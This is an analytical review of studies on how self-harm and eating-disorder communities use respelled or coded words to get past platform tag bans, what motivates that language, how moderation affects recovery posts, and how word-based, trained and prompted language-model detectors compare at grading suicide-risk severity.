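Chancellor and colleagues conclude that users adopted the variant spellings to get around Instagram's restrictions. That is a reasonable reading, but their study had no control group, and Instagram grew enormously between 2011 and 2014. More users will produce more spellings of almost any tag.

Estimating how much the ban increased respellings requires a control group of similar tags that Instagram left alone. If respellings of the banned tags rose from 100 to 400 a month while respellings of the other tags rose from 100 to 250, the ban would explain only 150 of the 300 additional monthly respellings.

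The list of 672 tags is also broader than a list of evasions, because it includes ordinary inflections and foreign spellings. If a platform banned #greyday, to use an invented example, someone who wrote #greydays might just have been using the plural. Counting such tags as variants makes sense in a study of spelling, but it inflates any estimate of how many people were evading a filter.

The 15% to 30% gap in participation may come from how search works. A search for a banned tag returns nothing, so a post that carries only that tag gets no visitors from search, while a post with an unblocked variant still gets some. Posts with variants would then attract more responses even if their writers and readers were no more committed than anyone else. Or the most committed members may have learned the variants first. In either case, the gap doesn't show that the ban made anyone more devoted to an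 eating disorder.

Stewart and colleagues, who studied the same community, found that newcomers drove the move towards stranger spellings. These users started with the spellings furthest from the original tags instead of working up to them. Many presumably arrived after the bans and had never lost a tag themselves. So a ban may start a practice that users continue because they imitate others and want to belong, and lifting the ban might not end it.

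The timing is better evidence that blocking tags led users to adopt longer spellings. In Moreno's account, each extra letter became popular after Instagram had blocked the previous version, which the habit of lengthening words for emphasis wouldn't explain.

Something similar happened on TikTok in June 2025. Under pressure from European regulators, the company blocked searches for a popular weight-loss tag. TikTok said in a statement quoted in The Star (2025) that the tag had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content". The next day, an opinion piece in Marie Claire reported that a respelled version had taken its place. This is only one writer's observation, and the respelling may have existed before the block, but language doesn't usually change overnight on its own.

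People also use coded language when they face no ban. Gerrard cites research on punk fans in New Brunswick who used shared signals on social media to organise underground shows. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) describes slang as a way to strengthen a group's identity and keep its activity secret. The evidence therefore supports the claim that banning a tag prompts some users to respell it, but gives much less reason to think that bans cause the nicknames, substitutes and in-jokes that any close group tends to develop.

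### Posts that carry no tag at all

A respelled tag still leaves something for a filter to match. To learn how much eating-disorder content had no tag, Gerrard looked for it without searching by tag. On Instagram, Gerrard found 96 relevant accounts through their names and profiles, then read 1,612 posts from the 74 that were public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed eating-disorder topics and read 20 posts from each of 50 of the accounts the site recommended.

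| | Posts read | Posts with a tag | Share with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 | 35% |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 | 22% |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 | 30% |

Even a complete list of banned tags would have missed 70% of the posts in Gerrard's study, because they had no tags. Gerrard attributes this partly to users' awareness of moderation, and some profiles support that explanation. Some users announced backup accounts in case the platform closed their main one, and others wrote that they were "not-pro-anything", apparently to reassure a moderator. But the 70% is a poor measure of evasion, because people often leave ordinary posts untagged too and there is no figure for how many posts had tags before 2012.

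Search bans did not stop everyone from using the plain words. In *Nonsuicidal self‑injury on Instagram*, Giordano, Lundeen and colleagues downloaded 1,217,208 posts that carried at least one of five popular self-injury tags. Use of three tags rose over time, one stayed about level and one fell. The plain self-harm tag, which Instagram had blocked by the time Moreno spoke to KNKX, was among those that rose. According to a summary on the website HomeWord, the number of posts rose from between 58,000 and 68,000 a month in early 2018 to more than 112,000 in December.

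These raw counts aren't adjusted for Instagram's growth during the year. They also mix very different posts. One of the five tags promotes awareness of self-harm, and one of the researchers told the press that a tagged post could be a way of asking for help. But the counts do suggest that many people kept typing the plain tag, whether because they didn't know about the block, didn't care, or weren't trying to reach strangers.

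More recent studies of self-harm on TikTok describe content with even fewer words for a filter to match. *Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) found that 82.2% of post titles did not mention mental illness or disorder, and that TikTok had not put a sensitive-content notice on any of the posts. The study suggests that indirect language may be the reason. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of plainly worded posts, so it is also possible that TikTok rarely adds such notices to anything. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* (2025) describes videos that allude to self-harm through pictures of everyday objects, with captions that hint at a meaning without stating it.

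### When the platform delivers the content

A ban on searching for a tag affects only people who would search for it. Picardo and colleagues describe a survey of young adults in which 43% had seen self-harm content on Instagram, most often by accident.

Gerrard's experience helps explain how users can come across eating-disorder content by accident. Tumblr showed a warning to anyone who searched for certain terms, but it let users follow the same terms as topics and then sent them related posts on their front page and by email. Pinterest emailed suggestions almost daily, and after Gerrard had browsed boards about eating disorders, it also suggested searches about death and suicide. Gerrard had not posted anything, liked anything or followed other users. The content took careful work to find at first but later became "almost inescapable".

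This was one researcher's experience on newly created accounts, so we can't infer from it what an average teenager saw. It does show that the company's search filter treated a subject as dangerous while its recommendation system treated the same subject as an interest.

The death of Molly Russell, a teenager, led Instagram to announce stricter rules in 2019, but the platform continued to recommend suicide and self-harm content. For *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023), a report by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after her, researchers opened accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl, looked at self-harm and depressive content, and then let Instagram's short-video feed play. Of the 100 videos it recommended, 99 contained what the foundation counts as harmful material, and 55 referred to suicidal thoughts.

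The foundation's definition is broad and includes intense hopelessness or misery, on the grounds that a large amount of such material may do harm even if a single post does not. All 99 of those videos met this part of the definition, while 13 promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm. The accounts had already shown an interest in the subject, so the figure reflects what Instagram offered to people who were already looking, arguably the group that matters most.

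### What Instagram's 2019 changes achieved

The same investigation found that the changes had mixed results. Instagram had largely removed graphic images of self-harm. An earlier study found wounds in 20% of posts under two suicide tags, while the foundation found few among the 564 posts it examined. The samples aren't equivalent, since the earlier study sampled posts at random, while the foundation chose the posts with the most engagement under seven different tags. But the drop is large and involves the kind of post Instagram had specifically promised to remove, so it probably reflects a real change.

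Instagram restricted tags inconsistently. It had blocked some that were notorious in 2019 and put others behind a warning, but respelled versions of equally obvious words remained open, some with thousands of posts and some without any link to a helpline. On some results pages, Instagram invited visitors to post with the tag themselves and gave them a button that opened the phone's camera. Some users had also switched to tags in a language that Instagram moderated less closely.

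Of the 564 posts, 22% referred to suicide or self-harm, and 13% promoted or glorified it, so a determined reader could still find such posts four years after the company had promised to hide them. The foundation sampled popular posts under tags it selected because people use them for such posts, so the percentages don't estimate how much of Instagram is harmful.

On Pinterest, the researchers still found suicide and self-harm content, but they couldn't repeat the analysis because users there now seldom tag it. This fits Gerrard's finding about untagged posts. It also means that a study that counts tags may report a success when people have merely stopped using them.

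### Coded tags for recovery

People who evade a filter may not be trying to post something harmful. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) collected 14,816 TikTok videos about eating disorders, dieting and body image, posted between December 2016 and April 2023. They mapped the 612 tags that appeared at least 30 times, linking any two that shared a video. Ten tags looked to them like attempts to evade moderation, and all ten were in a cluster about recovery from eating disorders.

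The researchers reviewed the videos by hand and found that the five most common coded tags often led to encouragement and advice on recovery. Another led to many videos that glorified eating disorders. TikTok had blocked searches for three of the remaining four coded tags. It had also blocked an ordinary recovery tag, which would explain why people who wanted to talk about getting better misspelled their tags, and would mean that the ban pushed some of the most helpful speech on the subject into code.

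The classification has the same weakness as the list of 672 Instagram variants. One of the ten supposed evasions is the Polish word for anorexia, so a Polish teenager who uses it isn't disguising the term.

Ten in 612 is probably an undercount, because the method would miss much of the coded language. A new code has fewer than 30 uses at first, and a collection that starts from known keywords can find an unknown substitute only if the substitute appears in a video with one of those keywords. The study is more informative about who used the codes it did find.

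Bickham and colleagues worry that coded tags could lead vulnerable people to harmful videos, because the tags often appear alongside ordinary ones. One misspelled recovery tag appeared on 61 videos, and 55 of them also carried the general recovery tag. This overlap is alarming only if the coded videos are harmful, and many of them weren't. An automatic emotion detector rated the coded videos' descriptions as sadder and more fearful than mainstream ones, but optimism was still the most common emotion, which is roughly what one would expect from people in recovery.

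### Searching with plain and obscured words

A platform's ban applies only to its own search box, so users can still turn to outside search engines. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commissioned a study of what these engines return, *One Click Away* by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues. It used 30 search terms, ten each for self-injury, suicide and eating disorders. Some were common phrases, and others were "cryptic" terms that communities use among themselves. To illustrate the cryptic terms without naming any, the study uses the example of an imaginary society that disapproves of dancing, where people write "d@nse" to escape a filter for "dance".

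In March 2023, researchers entered each term into five search engines, searching separately for web pages, images and videos, and collected up to 100 links from each search. Two people judged each of the 37,647 links, spending no more than a minute per link. The two agreed on 69% of the links, and other people settled the rest.

| Subject | Links | Share that promoted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
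| Non-suicidal self-injury | 11,970 | 25% |
| Suicide | 13,054 | 12% |
| Eating disorders | 12,623 | 29% |
| All | 37,647 | 22% |

Of the overall 22%, cryptic terms accounted for 19 percentage points and plain terms for 3. Jussim and colleagues conclude that a user is six times more likely to encounter harmful content with a cryptic term than with a plain one. That follows only if each kind of term produced half the links, because 19 and 3 are shares of all links. The next table varies how many of the 30 terms were cryptic, assuming that every term returned the same number of links.

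| Cryptic terms out of 30 | Harmful share, cryptic | Harmful share, plain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 4.5% | 12.7 |
| 15 | 38% | 6% | 6.3 |
| 20 | 28.5% | 9% | 3.2 |
| 25 | 22.8% | 18% | 1.3 |

The direction of the result is the same in all four cases, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the mix. With 25 cryptic terms, it would be modest.

Even a large ratio wouldn't necessarily mean that a filter had failed. Charities, newspapers and doctors all write about suicide in plain words, so a search in plain words can return plenty of helpful pages. Hardly anyone outside the community writes "d@nse". Jussim and colleagues call this a *data void*, a query for which little reliable information exists. They also picked the cryptic terms by studying communities that promote these behaviours, so it is unsurprising that the terms led back there. A search engine could improve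 its results for such a term by showing a helpline or a recovery page at the top, without blocking anything.

The finding about plain terms is reassuring because someone who types an ordinary phrase about suicide, perhaps in distress and without knowing these communities, seems more likely to get prevention material than content that encourages it.

### Platforms with weaker moderation

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on three platforms and found large differences, which suggests that bans had some effect. Twitter, now X, had been lenient. TikTok sent people who searched for pro-anorexia terms to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned its pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018.

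The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets from late 2022 and early 2023 and nearly 400,000 Reddit posts and comments, and used the same TikTok videos as Bickham and colleagues. On Twitter, explicit pro-anorexia tags formed a dense cluster linked to tags that glorified self-harm and suicide. The users who posted them mostly retweeted others in their own groups and had little contact with anyone else. TikTok's eating-disorder tags were more about recovery, and Reddit's eating-disorder forums were linked to many others on fitness, diet and mental health.

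On all three platforms, people vented and others replied with more warmth than the original posts contained. Lerman and colleagues argue that moderation can therefore remove the encouragement to starve without removing the emotional support. They also say that on Twitter, this support helped keep people in groups that were bad for them.

The comparison is between platforms at roughly the same time, not before and after a ban, and the platforms differ in far more than their rules. For example, a retweet network can form an isolated cluster more easily than a set of Reddit forums can. The sampling may also have made TikTok look better than it was, because if the researchers' keywords included terms that TikTok blocks, the collection could have missed the worst videos. Some of the people Reddit expelled in 2018 may have moved to Twitter, in which case Reddit improved partly by making Twitter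 worse.

The software that scored toxicity responds to insults and obscenities, so it gave high scores to Twitter users who angrily criticised the pro-anorexia groups. A calm post that recommends starvation could score close to zero. Twitter's explicit tags and closed groups are stronger evidence against the platform than those scores.

Platforms' own figures are inconclusive. TikTok's reported violations for eating-disorder content rose from 0.087% in 2023 to 3.669% in early 2024. Lerman and colleagues cite this rise as a sign that the company had stepped up its efforts, but the figure would also have risen if users had posted more of this content or if TikTok had widened its definition of it.

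Twitter also comes close to a control group for testing whether bans create codes. Its pro-anorexia users had little need to hide, yet they still used their own nicknames for the community in posts, along with explicit tags. The misspelled recovery tags turned up on TikTok, where the ordinary version was blocked. The Polish word appeared on both platforms, as expected of a word that already existed in another language. This supports the narrow claim that bans lead to respellings, though the evidence is all about eating disorders. For self-harm, Lerman and colleagues cite only an earlier report that posts mentioning it on Twitter rose by 500% between October 2021 and August 2022, with no comparison to a stricter platform.

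### An evaded ban may still have an effect

Three weeks after TikTok's 2025 block, Michigan Public (2025) reported that plenty of people were still promoting unhealthy eating on TikTok and elsewhere. Tom Quinn of the eating-disorder charity Beat had expected this, saying in remarks reprinted by The Washington Times (2025) that users "will very often find workarounds". Both observations concern whether the content survived, not how many people still saw it.

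Suppose 1,000 people a month search for a harmful tag, and after the platform bans it, 200 of them learn the new spelling. A researcher who studies the new spelling will find a community of 200 where there had been none and correctly report that users evaded the ban, even though the number of people who reach the content by searching has fallen by 80%. If the platform also recommends the same posts to 5,000 people who never search, total exposure has fallen by only 13%, from 6,000 people to 5,200.

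None of the tag studies counted the users who gave up. Chancellor and colleagues could observe people who switched to a variant tag, but not people who searched, found nothing and did something else. Any study of posts has this limitation, because people who leave the conversation stop posting in it. The platforms could use their search logs to count these users.

Gerrard writes that blanket bans on tags "do not work" but also calls Instagram's tag moderation "mostly successful" at restricting access. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different people. A curious newcomer who knows only the plain word meets a warning or an empty page, while an established member already follows relevant accounts, gets recommendations and may never see the warning. Gerrard suspects that the bans exist mainly to protect newcomers. The Ofcom study's results for plain search terms fit that view.

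Tag bans also affect people seeking support, which makes the trade-off look worse. The TikTok users who misspelled their recovery tags had done nothing that a platform should want to prevent. Even a plain self-harm tag covers a wide range of posts. In one study that Picardo and colleagues reviewed, more than half of 602 images with such a tag on Twitter, Instagram and Tumblr contained no explicit self-harm, and their themes included recovery and belonging. Blocking the tag hides all of these posts from people looking for others who are trying to recover.

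A tag ban is much better suited to shielding readers than to recognising who is at risk. Blocking the plain word may be enough to shield readers, since most people know no other. Recognising risk depends on detecting established members, who are the most likely to know alternatives. Instagram's alerts to parents, which count a teenager's searches for terms about suicide or self-harm, have the same weakness. They can reach the family of a teenager who types the plain phrase several times in an evening, but one who has spent months in these communities may search for a term that isn't on the list, or may not need to search.

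## Why people use coded words, according to users and community studies

People may use a coded word to evade a filter, hide the subject from family or other outsiders, show that they belong to a group, or soften something that is painful to say. One word can serve several of these purposes, and people can keep using it out of habit when none of them applies any more. Counting tags shows that people changed their wording but not why, so it doesn't establish that coded language is "adaptive", which implies that people changed their words because of a filter and would change them again if the filter changed.

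### What TikTok creators believe about the filter

Creators readily say that they use coded words to evade moderation. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 TikTok creators who used algospeak to get past moderation they considered inconsistent and biased. The interviews took place in June and July 2022. The creators were aged 19 to 32, mostly lived in the United States, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. They covered subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, comedy and books. None mainly covered self-harm, but one comedy creator had noticed that TikTok moderated anything about death and so used "unaliving" to talk about suicide.

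The creators didn't know which words TikTok penalised. They worked out rules by trial and error, by reading the community guidelines and by watching what other creators did. One came to believe TikTok had a secret "list of unapproved words" after it deleted the sound from a video that named a sex toy. Most concluded that TikTok searched captions, tags and on-screen text for keywords, so some said the plain word aloud and wrote a coded one. Others whispered because they suspected that TikTok also monitored speech.

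Another creator said that TikTok suppressed a video on LGBTQ+ issues ten times and allowed it on the eleventh, by which point it contained a lot of algospeak. That experience would persuade almost anyone that algospeak works, whether or not it does. 12 of the 19 creators also described the moderation as random, and people can learn false rules from a random filter. If the filter removed three videos in ten by chance, a creator who reposted a removed video with a coded word would succeed seven times in ten and could easily credit the coded word.

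The creators' main complaint was that moderation ignored context. One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault wrote the word "harassment", and TikTok removed the video for harassment. A version with the word partly disguised stayed up. A word filter would make this mistake, but the creators couldn't see what had triggered a removal, and some suspected that hostile viewers had reported their videos.

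The people interviewed also thought that TikTok was getting better at detecting their codes. In their experience, it soon detected a word with a digit in place of a letter, while a new word such as "unalive" went undetected for longer. TikTok does act on some coded terms. When the researchers searched it for 70 such terms to find people to interview, three, including two for suicide, returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline.

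The researchers recruited interviewees by messaging 198 creators who had already used a coded term, so the sample can't show how many creators never use one. Even in this group, one creator had talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised to see others disguise the word: "you really think that they're checking that?"

### Changing words because of a rumour

Zhao studied this question on a much larger scale, with 200,913 Chinese-language videos from 96 YouTube channels. Each video retells the plot of a film with narration and captions. At least 73 of the channels also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger audience. Software extracted the captions, a language model flagged words the creators had likely altered, and Zhao checked the results by hand. The final list of 2,067 altered terms includes only words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese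 characters, so it misses emoji and substitute words.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing most often, yet still wrote them plainly more than 94% of the time. Most creators evidently didn't think that one plain word would make a video fail.

Some of the rules creators were following may not exist. A Douyin vice-president said that its word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that the circulating lists of forbidden words are rumours. Zhao also restored a sample of captions to their original wording and ran them through two commercial checkers that creators use before posting. At least one checker flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 36%. The checkers also raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left alone.

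Zhao concludes that what users believe about moderation matters more than what the platform moderates. The evidence makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. The checkers' results show that creators and checker companies disagree about the rules, but Zhao couldn't observe what Douyin's filter does. An executive also has a reason to play down the company's restrictions.

At least one of the rules is real, since Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best". In videos that contained a paid advertisement, creators altered superlatives and words like "first" 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% in their other videos from the same days. They altered words about the police less often in the videos with advertisements, 1.3% of the time compared with 3.3%. Creators may follow a known rule more carefully when money is at stake and follow rumours more loosely, though Zhao found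 no clear explanation for the lower rate for police words.

People who believe a word is banned also have a reason to keep using coded words after the ban ends. They would have to hear about the change and trust it before going back to the plain words.

The altered captions appeared on YouTube as well as Douyin, but this is weak evidence that people carry the habit from one platform to another. The captions are part of the picture, so they stay in the video when someone uploads the same file to YouTube. The creators disguised the text they expected a machine to read but left the narration unaltered, so viewers hear the plain word while they read the coded one.

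Yates (2024) provides better evidence of a lasting habit in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, an interview with the anthropology professor Kendra Calhoun. Calhoun says that "unalive" is easy to find on Twitter and that some coded words have moved into offline conversation, where there is no filter to evade.

### Slang in self-injury communities

*Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* examines slang on two Reddit forums about self-harm. The researchers took 16 slang words from a post where a member explained them, chose the five most common, and collected three months of threads containing at least one of the five. After they removed literal uses and empty posts, 410 threads remained. Three coders read them all, developed categories from the content, and gave each thread one main theme.

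| Main theme of the thread | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging and support | 103 | 25% |
| Medical care and managing harm | 102 | 25% |
| Sarcasm and self-deprecation | 67 | 16% |
| Curiosity about self-harm | 54 | 13% |
| Addiction and relapse | 26 | 6% |
| Self-worth and validation | 25 | 6% |
| Concealing and managing scars | 25 | 6% |
| Negative consequences | 8 | 2% |

Members use slang when they ask for company or advice, so a filter that misses the slang may miss a request for help. But the themes describe what each thread was about and don't explain why the writer chose a slang word. Someone who wanted someone to talk to might have posted the same request in plain words. Because the study had no comparison group of threads without slang, it can't show that slang creates a sense of belonging.

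The two forums offer a rough test of whether members used slang mainly to get past moderators. Moderators of one forum enforced its rules strictly, while the other was far more lenient, so if evasion were the main reason, the strict forum should have more slang. The researchers collected 239 threads with slang from the strict forum and 241 from the lenient one, and they report no significant difference in how often the slang words appeared.

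This is weak evidence against evasion, because the strict forum had about twice as many members and the study doesn't report what share of all threads used slang. The statistics are also doubtful. The study reports no significant difference between the forums in the eight themes either, yet 80 threads about medical care came from the strict forum and 22 from the lenient one. For sarcasm, the counts were 8 and 59. A sound test would easily have detected differences that large.

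Some people may also use slang for secrecy, although it hides very little on a public forum openly devoted to self-harm, especially after a member has posted a glossary. It does exclude some newcomers, and in four threads people asked what the words meant. Coded tags don't keep out curious adults either. In Metcalfe and Smith's *Hearing the hidden hashtags* (2017), a trainee psychologist describes finding self-harm communities on Instagram by chance while preparing a presentation, then clicking from one tag to the next.

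There is little evidence that people use coded words to soften the subject. Many members joked about their own distress, which may make it easier to mention. In two threads, members complained about the slang. One objected that it gave "cute nicknames" to serious issues, so at least that member thought it softened them.

Some TikTok users plainly considered moderation when they posted about self-injury. For *Digital mental health and hidden support*, two coders checked 400 posts on the subject from early 2024 against a list of 103 features. About a quarter of the posts came from searches for nine tags, and the rest from the feed of an account that imitated a young user. Some captions begged TikTok not to ban the writer or asked viewers to block the account instead of reporting it.

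Other features suggest that users wanted to find company. More than half of the posts urged viewers to engage, for instance by following the account. Calhoun similarly argues that coded words in general often depend on shared knowledge, so they signal a social connection to anyone who understands them. The 54% who had an anonymous or fictional profile picture may have wanted to hide from people they knew. That motive is less plausible for the 44% who used a personal photo, though even they might have hoped that a parent who glanced at the screen wouldn't understand.

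The researchers also found that 97.5% of the accounts were still active and suggest that much of their content had therefore got past moderation. But they had excluded deleted posts and suspended accounts, which made a high figure almost inevitable. They acknowledge that their conclusions about motives are tentative because they didn't interview anyone. The TikTok creators who explained their motives mostly made videos about subjects other than self-harm, so neither kind of study asked people who self-harm why they chose a particular word.

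### When moderation removes recovery posts

The problem with context that creators complain about has serious consequences when the subject is self-harm. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. The survey asked whether a platform had ever censored or removed their posts, and how that had affected them at the time.

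| What the post contained | Had one censored or removed | Of those, found it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% |

More people reported losing a post about recovery than one about self-harm. But people may post about recovery far more often, and respondents classified their own posts, so this doesn't show that most removals were mistakes. Many removals also involved pictures, so a filter that understood words perfectly would prevent only some of them.

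Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, interviewed 20 people with eating disorders about content they had lost. One woman who was trying to regain weight said Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin, which left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". Another used to reread her old posts to see whether her obsessive thoughts were becoming less frequent. She had also relied on a Reddit forum for advice on difficult days, until Reddit banned it.

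A third woman lost her Tumblr account and, with it, contact with people who had told her she wasn't alone. She opened new accounts but mostly stopped posting, and she grew nervous about replying to anyone who mentioned eating disorders. The study can't show how common such experiences are, because every participant had had content removed. But it does show that people may respond to moderation by posting less, and a filter can't catch messages they are too frightened to write, even if it gets better at decoding coded words.

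Platforms accept these losses because the content can also do harm. In Huck's *TikTokers are using secret hashtags to discuss self-harm*, a TikTok spokesperson said that the company bans content that promotes or normalises self-harm but supports people who share their experiences safely. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 77% of respondents with a history of self-harm said that seeing such content had led them to harm themselves more severely. Of all respondents, 83% had come across it without searching, and 86% had first seen it at 14 or younger.

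These are recollections from volunteers, many of them recruited through a register for self-harm research, so they can't establish how often the content causes harm in the wider population, but a platform would be reckless to ignore them. Half of the respondents thought the restrictions platforms introduced in 2019 made social media safer, but 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated.

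Platforms could avoid part of this conflict by hiding a post from everyone except its writer instead of deleting it. Deletion protects readers but also destroys something the writer may have been using as a diary. In the survey, 85% wanted the option to keep such posts for themselves. Writers would keep their record this way, though they would still lose support from other people.

Allowing recovery posts also leaves out people who aren't recovering. Wadham (2025) argues in a thesis that proposed policies on self-harm content focus only on the recovery narrative. If platforms accept only recovery stories, someone who still self-harms and wants to say so has a reason to use coded language, pretend to be recovering, or say nothing.

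The survey also gives reason not to assume that everyone changed their language in response to restrictions. Only about one respondent in ten said that the 2019 restrictions had changed what they posted, while about a third said that they had changed what they saw. However, the question wasn't about wording. The respondents were also about 19 on average in 2022, so many would have been new to social media in 2019 and may have used coded words from the start.

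### What the explanations predict for a private chat

Someone who writes "unalive" on TikTok may still write it to an AI chatbot, where they have no audience or post to protect. Whether they do depends on why they used it on TikTok.

| Reason for the coded word | Likely wording in a private chat |
|---|---|
| Evading a filter | Plain, unless the person expects a refusal or an alert |
| Hiding from family or outsiders | Plain, unless someone else might read the chat |
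| Showing membership of a group | Plain, because no other member is there to recognise the code |
| Softening a painful subject | Coded, because the plain word hurts in private too |
| Habit | Coded, but the person switches easily if asked |

If people use coded words mainly to evade a filter, their wording should depend on whether they expect the chatbot company to show a helpline banner or alert their parents. The Chinese captions suggest that even a rumour of such alerts could lead people to use coded words again.

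People who use coded words to hide from their families would probably write differently on a shared tablet than on a locked phone. They would also need a code that the chatbot understands and a parent doesn't, which is difficult if the parent can look the word up.

The prediction about membership is less certain, because people can treat a chatbot as a kind of insider. Someone might use a forum's slang to see whether the chatbot recognizes it and responds without alarm. If the chatbot asks what the slang means, the person may explain, or may decide it's no better than the adults they already avoid.

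The wish to avoid a painful word would be the hardest motive for a company to influence, since the person isn't responding to the filter. A more lenient policy or a promise of privacy wouldn't make the plain word less painful. In a transcript, this motive would look the same as habit until the chatbot asked directly whether the person was thinking about suicide. Someone who says "unalive" out of habit could answer yes, while someone who needs the softer word may change the subject.

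Researchers could test these predictions by comparing what the same volunteers write in public posts and in private chats, then asking them about the differences, but none of these studies did so. If most people use coded words to evade filters or to recognise one another, the words should appear less often in chatbot conversations than on TikTok. If people more often use them to soften what they say or out of habit, moving to a private chat will make little difference, and a chatbot's detector will have to interpret the words people already use.

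## Word-based, trained and prompted detectors compared on the same texts

A detector that responds to meaning should handle changing vocabulary better than one that counts words. To test this, researchers need to run both detectors on the same texts and compare the results with an expert's judgments. If they use different texts for each detector, one may score higher only because its texts were easier to classify.

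Krishnan and colleagues compared word-counting classifiers, encoders, OpenAI's moderation API and nine prompted language models on the same 516 posts from a Reddit crisis forum.

### How the researchers set up the test

They collected the posts by hand during one week in May 2026, browsing the forum's public listing instead of searching for keywords. A post therefore didn't need to contain any particular word to be included. They left out posts that were too short to judge. As the collection grew, they favoured posts that seemed likely to belong to severity levels that had few examples, so the mix of severity levels doesn't match the forum's.

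A psychiatrist defined four levels of severity, wrote the instructions for the language models and then rated every post. The psychiatrist rated 127 posts as Indicator (no sign of personal risk), 54 as Ideation (passive ideation or serious distress), 123 as Behavior (active ideation with signs such as urgency) and 212 as Attempt (a past or imminent attempt). For a simpler test, the researchers grouped Indicator and Ideation as low severity, and Behavior and Attempt as high severity.

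The researchers trained the word-counting classifiers and the encoders on the psychiatrist's ratings. They split the posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every post. The language models got only the written instructions. The moderation API returns scores, not severity levels, so the researchers took a weighted average of its three self-harm scores and divided it into four bands. They chose the cut-offs by eye from the distribution of scores for these same posts.

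| Detector | F1, high severity | Macro F1, four levels | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (trained) | 0.858 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| MentalBERT encoder (trained) | 0.818 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 0.724 | 0.509 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 0.855 | 0.498 | 0.684 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (prompted) | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 |

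### Separating low from high severity

Counting words separated low from high severity as well as the API did. Both scored higher than every prompted model, although Llama scored only 0.003 lower than word counting.

This F1 score favours detectors that raise many alarms. Of the 516 posts, 335 are high-severity, so flagging every post would score 0.79. With the standard instructions, five of the nine prompted models scored lower than that, including GPT-4o and the newer Claude Fable 5, so all five must have rated some high-severity posts too low.

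Different instructions can partly correct this. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level whenever it was unsure, its F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.818. So the prompted models scored lower at least partly because they were too reluctant to rate posts as severe, and a company could adjust that without a better model.

### Grading severity

The ranking changes when a detector has to pick one of four levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.562, compared with 0.395 for the API and 0.400 for the word counter. The 95% intervals for Haiku (0.52 to 0.60) and the API (0.35 to 0.44) don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of posts.

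The word counter scored badly mainly because it never rated a post as Ideation. It had only about 43 examples of that level each time it was trained, and ignoring the level hardly hurt its overall accuracy. It rated 56.8% of posts correctly, second only to Haiku's 59.1%. A company that looked only at accuracy could conclude that counting words is nearly as good as the best language model, even though it missed every Ideation post.

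Passive ideation was hard for the other detectors too. The best F1 for the Ideation level was 0.324, from Gemini when instructed to choose the higher level. Krishnan and colleagues argue that a single post often doesn't contain enough information to separate passive ideation from general distress. People can also express a passive wish entirely in ordinary words, so this weakness would matter even if nobody used coded language.

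### Over-rated posts and alarm fatigue

The API tended to rate posts at the top level, Attempt. It gave that rating to 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. If a company sent every post rated Attempt to an emergency team, the team would receive at least 90 posts that the psychiatrist had rated lower.

OpenAI's API also had trouble recognising posts with no sign of personal risk. Its F1 for the Indicator level, which includes people asking how to help a suicidal friend, was about 0.4, compared with 0.786 for Haiku. Such posts are full of alarming content, which OpenAI built the API to flag, so a high score isn't exactly a malfunction, but treating it as a measure of the writer's risk is an error.

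Krishnan and colleagues warn that indiscriminate flagging causes *alarm fatigue*, in which reviewers see so many false or exaggerated alarms that they stop giving each one proper attention. This is a prediction, since the study didn't observe reviewers. Krishnan and colleagues support it with earlier research on clinical risk questionnaires, which produce many false positives and add to clinicians' workload. If the prediction is right, a detector that over-rates severity could cause reviewers to miss people it had correctly flagged.

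More elaborate or expensive uses of language models mostly didn't help with these posts. Asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435. A majority vote among three models reached 0.542, and Claude Fable 5, at about seven times Haiku's price, reached 0.520. But giving Haiku 32 posts with the psychiatrist's ratings as examples raised its agreement with the psychiatrist on the remaining posts from a kappa of 0.698 to 0.769.

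At list price, Haiku cost $1.05 per thousand posts, while OpenAI's moderation API is free. At Haiku's rate, a chatbot company would spend about $105,000 a day to check 100 million messages of similar length. It might therefore use a less expensive detector first, and the language model could then catch only the coded messages that the first detector passed on.

### Short statements give a different result

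The researchers also tested the prompted models and the API on 405 single-sentence statements that a clinician had written for this test. Of these, 180 didn't refer to suicide, such as "My shoes are tied." The prompted models agreed with the clinician much more closely (kappas between 0.80 and 0.90) than they had with the psychiatrist about the Reddit posts. Their F1 for high severity was between 0.84 and 0.93. The API's F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers converted its scores into severity levels.

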